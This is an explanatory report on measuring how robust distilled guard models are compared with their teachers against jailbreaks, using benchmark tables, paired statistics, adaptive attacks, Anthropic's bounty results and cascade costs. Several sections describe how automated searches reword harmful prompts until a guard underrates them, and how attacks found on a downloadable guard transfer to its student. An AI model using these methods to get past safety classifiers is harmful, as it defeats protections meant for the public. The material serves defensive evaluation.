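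A model may also score higher on test prompts that a related model wrote. In an early version of the BELLS-O tests, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, well ahead of every other guard. Waibl and colleagues noticed that another Mistral model had generated some of those prompts. After an unrelated model paraphrased them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other guards' scores barely moved. Prompts written by a teacher could skew a comparison with its student in the same way.

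### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compares ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts put a request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a university thesis. The table leaves out a community version of the original Llama Guard because the paper doesn't give this breakdown for it. The last two columns cover all the prompts.

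| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 44.8% | 89.8% |
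| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 97.3% |

Every guard did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on public prompts, fell by 57 points. Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, a problem known as contamination, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it.

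Part of the fall comes from the different shares of harmless prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that passes almost everything will score better on the public set. The totals imply that Llama Guard 3 8B blocked about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so almost all of its 26-point fall in accuracy comes from this difference. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard-8B still shows a large drop, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts blocked to at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

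Chance can't explain a fall that large either, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points. But the new prompts came from a single study, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that seemed likely to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable, so a guard may be right to call some of the supposed attacks harmless. One is a question about how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign, and another is a request to a shop for a late refund because the customer's grandmother has died.

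The wording of a guard's instructions can also affect its accuracy. Young tried seven formats on five of the guards. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point, so the format probably doesn't explain its fall. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, enough to change its place in the ranking.

Waibl and colleagues' results also suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. On a test set that was about 60% new, Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. The prompts were deliberately unambiguous, and Waibl and colleagues counted the guard's "controversial" verdict as harmful. The guard seems to handle new prompts well when the harm is obvious, but much less well when a request comes with a respectable reason. That is still a serious weakness, though an operator would fix it with different training data rather than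 by removing public prompts from the training set, which wouldn't help.

Young also found that the smaller model beat the larger in two families. Llama Guard 3 1B classified 59.9% of all prompts correctly, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version, and ShieldGemma-2B scored 62.4%, compared with 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B. Much of the smaller Llama Guard's lead comes from overblocking. It passed only 64.1% of the harmless prompts, while the larger model passed 97.3%. Because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful, a guard that blocked everything would have scored 64.7%, higher than seven of the ten guards tested.

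The two ShieldGemma models passed similar shares of the harmless prompts (94.3% and 95.9%), so that result is harder to dismiss. But the difference between them is smaller than the effect of the instruction format on the 2-billion-parameter model. Neither comparison involves a known teacher and student or shows that a smaller guard is more robust.

### Comparing two guards prompt by prompt

Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal. On the hostile prompts, Cruz Filho and colleagues' Qwen2.5 student scored 0.568 and the teacher 0.588. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from the student being about five points worse to one point better. That range is consistent with equal performance, but also with a gap large enough to matter to an operator.

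The errors aren't independent, though, because both models judged the same prompts and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired comparison makes use of this by counting only the prompts that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to a student and a teacher with matched false-positive rates.

| | Teacher blocks | Teacher fails |
|---|---|---|
| Student blocks | 680 | 20 |
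| Student fails | 60 | 240 |

The student fails on 300 attacks and the teacher on 260. The separate 95% intervals for their failure rates are 27.2% to 32.8% for the student and 23.3% to 28.7% for the teacher. Because the intervals overlap, a reader might conclude that the models are about equally robust.

McNemar's test uses only the 60 attacks on which the student alone failed (b) and the 20 on which the teacher alone failed (c):

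χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / 80 = 20

If the two models were equally robust, each of the 80 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. A value of 20 or more would occur less than once in 100,000 tests, so the student is almost certainly weaker on attacks of this kind. The test doesn't measure the size of the difference, which is 40 attacks in 1,000, or 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 5.7 points.

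To show parity, a tester must decide in advance how large a difference would be too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With 1,000 attacks and 80 disagreements, the interval extends about 1.7 points either way, so a tester could confirm that two models are within two points of each other only if their totals were almost identical.

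McNemar's test assumes that the attacks are independent, which is often untrue of jailbreak collections. One set that Waibl and colleagues used has 9,069 prompts, all variations on eleven requests. A student that gets one request wrong may fail on hundreds of its variations for the same reason. It is safer to compute a confidence interval by resampling whole requests, keeping all the variations of each one together.

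Testing several students also raises the chance of a false positive. If six students were all as good as the teacher, six independent tests at the 5% level would still find at least one "significant" difference 26% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Young combined it with McNemar's test, as did Waibl and colleagues.

### Attacks tuned to each model

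All the tests so far in this section use fixed prompts, which can show that a student is weaker than its teacher but not that the two are equally robust, because an attacker whose first prompts fail will try others. Fomin makes the same point about holding out datasets, which tests a classifier on unfamiliar data but not against someone trying to evade it. According to Fomin, other researchers got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model reads) by adapting their attacks to each one.

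Each model needs to be tested with its own attacks because an automated search keeps whatever works on its target. Suppose the target gives a prompt a harm score of 0.9. The search tries many rewordings, keeps the one with the lowest score and repeats until the score drops below the threshold. The final prompt exploits words and phrases that this model underrates. Another model may underrate different ones, even if it learned from the first.

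In a hypothetical test, a tester starts with 500 harmful prompts that both the teacher and student guards block, and allows up to 100 rewordings of each.

| | Succeeds against the teacher | Succeeds against the student |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tuned to the teacher | 30% | 24% |
| Attacks tuned to the student | 9% | 55% |

The fair comparison is between each model's failure rate against attacks made for it, which is 30% for the teacher and 55% for the student. If testers developed attacks only on the teacher and replayed them on the student, the student would seem more robust, failing 24% of the time to the teacher's 30%. Attacks tuned only on the student would exaggerate its weakness, because it fails against them 55% of the time and the teacher only 9%.

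Replayed attacks instead measure how far the two models share weaknesses. That matters when an attacker can practise on one model but not on the other. For instance, anyone can download Llama Guard 3, search for prompts that fool it, and send them to a service that uses a student distilled from it. In the example, this attacker would succeed 24% of the time without first testing any prompts on the student. A full report of the gap would include all four figures.

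Waibl and colleagues left out automatically optimised attacks because such prompts are specific to the model they were found on. They also warn against testing guards with prompts from chatbot benchmarks, since a guard's score then depends partly on which chatbot the attacks were developed against.

Tuned attacks still allow a paired comparison, because McNemar's test can compare the number of starting requests for which the search succeeded against only the student with the number for which it succeeded against only the teacher.

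### What AutoAttack standardised for images

When testers tune attacks by hand, a model can also look robust because the tester didn't try hard enough. Research on image classifiers had this problem for years. In most papers, researchers tested their own defences with PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, and chose its settings themselves. A badly chosen step size or a masked gradient could make a weak defence look strong.

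Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a remedy. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. They then continue from the best picture found so far.
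- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and simply tries up to 5,000 changed pictures.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

One of the two PGD versions also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss, which very large logits can mask, as happened with defensive distillation. In its basic form, the new loss is

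DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. With logits of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class correct, the loss is −3/6 = −0.5. If a network multiplies all its logits by 20, the cross-entropy gradient all but vanishes, but this loss is −60/120, which is still −0.5. The attack can therefore continue as if nothing had changed.

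Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a slightly slower version of the attack. For 13 models, it was more than ten points lower.

AutoAttack uses the same procedure and effort for every model but generates different attacked images for each. This makes it useful for comparing a student with its teacher, since both face attacks made for them and neither result depends on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, and a stronger attack may find more errors. RobustBench therefore lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its accuracy, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

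Guard models have no equally accepted standard. A tester can apply the same idea by fixing the starting requests, the language model that rewrites them, the number of tries and what information about the target each attack can use. The tester then runs the whole search separately against the student and the teacher. Someone also has to check that the successful prompts still ask for something harmful, because any good guard will allow a rewording that has lost the original request. Finding out whether the chatbot behind the guard would answer these prompts requires testing the whole system.

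## How is the gap measured in a working system?

To measure the gap, a tester runs the system once with the student as its guard and once with the teacher, and compares how often attackers get the harmful help they wanted. Testing the guards alone isn't enough, because the chatbot may refuse or give a useless answer to a prompt that the guard has passed. Anthropic tested the safeguards on its Claude models by measuring what attackers obtained, but never compared a student with its teacher.

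### What the attacker obtains

An attack on a guarded chatbot succeeds only if the guard lets it through and the chatbot then gives a harmful answer. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both steps in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails. They ran nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind different guards and had GPT-4o score the answers for harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer got the top score.

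| Guard checking the prompts | Attacks that passed the guard | Attacks that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard (the original version) | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |

Llama Guard blocked 30% of the attacks but reduced the rate of harmful answers by only one point, so the chatbot would apparently have refused most of the blocked prompts anyway. Prompt Guard let through more than twice as many attacks as GuardReasoner, yet the rate of harmful answers was only 2.8 points higher. A student that lets through more attacks than its teacher may therefore increase harmful answers a lot or hardly at all, depending on which extra attacks it lets through.

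The result also depends on which language model the system uses. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), a study of filters for groups of cooperating language models, one filter blocked 20 attacks on a system that used GPT-5, 11 on one that used Qwen and none on one that used Llama. The Llama system still leaked nothing because the model itself rejected the attack, so someone who looked only at the outcome would have wrongly credited the filter.

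### The swap experiment

A fair comparison changes the guard and nothing else:

1. Build two versions of the system with the same chatbot, instructions and other filters. Put the student in one and the teacher in the other.
2. Set the thresholds so that both versions refuse the same share of real traffic.
3. Assign attackers to the versions at random, with the same goals, time, number of tries, pay and information. Let them tune their attacks to the version they face.
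4. Have graders who don't know which version produced an answer judge whether it contains what the attacker wanted.
5. Compare the attackers' success, along with the cost and delay of each version.

Matching refusal rates takes a lot of data. Anthropic's newest system refuses about 0.05% of queries, and estimating a rate that low to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 queries. Small test sets can't measure such low rates precisely. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports several guards with no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.9%, nearly 60 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's system.

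Testers also have to attack the whole system, because results for separate parts don't reliably predict the combined result. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, protected the chatbot Vicuna-7B with seven safeguards, any of which could block a request. One of them, a guard model, stopped nearly everything, so they also tested the other six without it. From separate tests of those six, they predicted that attackers would succeed on 47% of harmful requests, but attackers succeeded on 57% when the six were used together.

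The separate tests also understated how often the system refused harmless requests. Based on those tests, all seven safeguards together should have refused 60 of 100 harmless requests, but they refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards changed the chatbot's instructions or the prompt itself, so the parts behaved differently once they were connected. A student and a teacher with the same score in isolation could likewise behave differently in the same system.

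Graders also make mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader, a language model, refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the main attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. When the grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts differed for 4.7% of the pairs. Errors of that size hardly matter when a guard cuts attack success from 74% to 3%, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did, but they could hide a gap of two or three percentage points between a student and its teacher.

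### Constitutional Classifiers++

The classifiers that Anthropic tested look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They train on synthetic data, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four systems:

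- The older system has one classifier for prompts and a smaller one that checks answers without seeing the prompt. It protected Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt while the chatbot is still writing. It protected Claude Opus 4.
- The two-stage system is a cascade, in which a cheap model screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. The first classifier is about a third the size of the second and forwards about 10% of traffic. This system also protected Claude Opus 4.
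- The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's own internal activations, which costs almost nothing to compute. The probe forwards about 5.5% of traffic, and the verdict on those cases is a weighted average of the scores from the probe and the second classifier. It protected Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic offered people up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to many questions. Each system had eight target questions, and for each one a language model wrote a rubric listing the information in an unguarded model's answer. An answer the attacker obtained counted as harmful if it met at least half as many rubric items as the unguarded model's answer. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

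| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, older system = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

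Attackers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account. They found one such method for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the other two systems, although experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system with substantial effort and automated tools. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

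According to Anthropic's own summary, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4 and refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original classifiers. The 87% is relative to a refusal rate of 0.38%, published in 2025. The version of the older system that attackers faced in this study refused only 0.073% of harmless queries, and the final system refuses about a third fewer than that.

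These results don't isolate the effect of swapping one classifier for another, because the four systems protected three different chatbots and had different refusal rates. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the bounties and gave attackers the old questions and rubrics to practise on. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 made little difference, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

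The study's closest equivalent to a distilled student is a probe trained on the soft labels of a larger classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the second-stage one. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't report the teacher's results on the same exchanges, so the gap between student and teacher is unknown. They also found that hard labels from the synthetic data worked about as well as the teacher's soft labels.

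### Intervals for rare failures

With so few vulnerabilities, chance could account for much of the difference between the systems. If vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding k when the expected number is μ is

P(k) = e^(−μ) · μᵏ / k!

For the exchange classifier, which had two vulnerabilities, the exact 95% interval for μ runs from 0.24, where the chance of finding two or more is 2.5%, to 7.22, where the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing by 226 thousand queries gives 0.001 to 0.032 vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The same calculation for the older system's 13 vulnerabilities gives 6.92 to 22.23, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand.

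Cunningham and colleagues say that the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, though their published rates give 2.1. The confidence interval for its rate covers almost all of the older system's interval. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a direct test also gives only weak evidence of one. Attackers found 15 vulnerabilities across the two systems, two of them in the exchange classifier, which received 24.5% of the queries. If the systems were equally robust, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time. The exact 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.5-fold, which would make the exchange classifier twice as vulnerable as the older system, to 19-fold.

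The interval is 0.003 to 0.021 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the two-stage system and 0.0001 to 0.028 for the final system. The evidence for an improvement is somewhat stronger when the three newer designs are taken as a group. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older system, the probability of a difference at least this large would be between 4% and 5%. That calculation does not account for changes in the chatbots, questions and bounties.

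These intervals probably understate the true uncertainty. An attacker who finds one working method may submit several versions of it, so the vulnerabilities may not be independent. The query counts are also debatable. To exclude people who weren't really attacking, Anthropic counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. A stricter classifier refuses more queries, so the same person might count as an attacker on one system and not on another.

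A swap experiment that counted only high-risk vulnerabilities would require a very large number of queries. Suppose the teacher's rate is 0.0088 per thousand queries and the student's is twice that. A tester would need about 2.6 million queries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of the attackers on Anthropic's final system, that would take about 23,000 hours per version. A more practical test would measure a more common outcome, such as success on each question separately, or run the same automated attacker against both versions.

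### What a cascade can recover

When the teacher is too expensive to run on all traffic, an operator can use a cascade in which the student processes every input and the teacher checks only those the student forwards. The operator then needs to measure how much robustness the system loses because the teacher doesn't check the rest.

Suppose the student forwards 80% of attacks to the teacher, which would catch 95% of all attacks if it checked every one. If the two models' errors are independent, the system catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of attacks. The figure can be as low as 75% if the student forwards every attack the teacher would miss, or as high as 80% if it forwards none of them. Even a perfect teacher couldn't raise it above 80%. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes the same ceiling in web security, where a language model checks the alerts from an automated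 scanner and can't recover any weakness the scanner missed.

False alarms follow the same arithmetic. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that when two stages make independent errors, their combined false-positive rate is the product of their separate rates. If the student flags 10% of harmless prompts and the teacher flags 1%, the cascade refuses 0.1%. But if the student flags every harmless prompt that the teacher does, the cascade refuses 1%, the same as the teacher alone. This could easily happen with a distilled student, because it may have learned those false alarms from its teacher.

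Because the first stage forwards prompts instead of refusing them, an operator can set its threshold much lower than a stand-alone guard's. The student then forwards more attacks, but the teacher has more prompts to check. In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per query as the second and forwarded about 10% of traffic. The table uses that compute ratio and invented figures for the share of attacks forwarded. It assumes that the second stage independently catches 95% of the forwarded attacks.

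| Traffic forwarded | Attacks forwarded | Attacks the system catches | Cost, compared with running the second stage on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 76% | 35% |
| 5% | 90% | 86% | 38% |
| 10% | 96% | 91% | 43% |
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 53% |

Forwarding 10% of traffic instead of 2% raises compute by 23% and cuts missed attacks from 24% to 9%. Going from 10% to 20% raises compute by another 23% but cuts missed attacks by only about two percentage points. At 10%, the first stage accounts for 77% of the compute, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report, which explains why replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute saved so much. With the probe in place and only 5.5% of traffic forwarded, total compute falls from 43% to about 5.5%, in line with the roughly eightfold saving they measured.

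The share of attacks that the student forwards to the teacher has to be measured with attacks tuned to the student, because an attacker who keeps a prompt's score below the student's threshold never has to fool the teacher, however strong the teacher is. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-safeguard system, by contrast, every safeguard had a chance to block the attack.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested a slightly different cascade for Gemini, aimed at requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe passes prompts that score below one threshold, blocks those that score above a second, and sends the uncertain ones in between, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower average error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

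Kramár and colleagues' average weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it is a poor measure of how well attacks are caught. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. On a collection of existing jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. Flash can correct the probe's errors only when the probe's score is uncertain, so an operator needs to know how many of the disguised requests scored low enough to skip Flash's check. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

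### Attacks that spoil the answer

Some attacks get past a guard but leave the attacker with a bad answer, usually because the chatbot has to follow complicated instructions while working on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Its score fell to 32.3% under one attack that had worked against the older classifiers and to 49% under another.

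The loss is larger than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. Without an attack, Opus 4 scored 49.2 points above guessing. It scored 7.3 points above guessing with the first attack, about 15% of its normal advantage, and 24 points above with the second, about half. An attacker who needs correct technical help would gain much less from the first attack than from the second, even if both got past the guard equally often.

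This matters when comparing a student with its teacher. Suppose 50 attacks succeed against each. Simple rewording gets past the student, and its answers contain on average 90% of the detail an unguarded chatbot would give. Only elaborately disguised requests get past the teacher, and its answers contain on average 55%. All 100 answers pass a 50% threshold, so the student and teacher look equally robust. But the attackers obtained the equivalent of 45 full answers from the student and 27.5 from the teacher. Reporting the average rubric score as well as the number of successes would reveal the difference.

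A more capable chatbot reduces this benefit. The Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised requests that weaker ones can't. Upgrading the chatbot while keeping the same small guard may therefore make successful attacks more useful to the attacker, so an operator who does this should repeat the swap experiment.

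The strongest attacks can also leave a chatbot's answers mostly accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested one automated attack that evaded Anthropic's latest deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts on 25 harmful prompts, while the chatbots lost less than 5% of their accuracy. The bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak for the final system is therefore weak evidence that automated attackers would fail too.

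### Delay, memory and refusals

A student is worth using only if it saves enough to justify any loss of robustness, so the experiment also has to measure what each guard costs. Wang, Ji and colleagues use three measures:

- Extra delay is the average response time of the guarded system minus that of the chatbot alone.
- Extra memory is the increase in peak graphics-processor memory when the guard is running.
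- The false-positive rate has two versions, one for 805 ordinary instructions and one for 1,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious.

Delay is best measured on harmless traffic. When a guard blocks a prompt, the chatbot doesn't write an answer, so during an attack the guarded system can respond faster than the chatbot alone. The same guard adds more delay when it checks answers than when it checks prompts, because it has to wait for the chatbot to finish. Anthropic's exchange classifier avoids most of that wait by checking the answer as the chatbot writes it.

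The guards that stopped the most attacks tended to need more computing resources. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before judging a prompt, had the lowest attack success rate but was among the slowest and used the most memory. False alarm rates also varied widely. The highest were 22.1% on the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, from one version of a guard called SelfDefend, and 8.3% on the ordinary instructions, from GradientCuff.

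Wang, Ji and colleagues rank the guards by a simple average of five scores, two for security and one each for speed, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard comes first, although it let through 59.7% of the attacks, because it is fast, small and raises few false alarms. GuardReasoner comes last when it checks prompts. Such an average would nearly always favour a student over its teacher, because good scores on the last three measures can offset any number of missed attacks. An operator can avoid this by first setting limits on delay, memory use and false alarms, then choosing the guard that lets attackers obtain the least within those limits.
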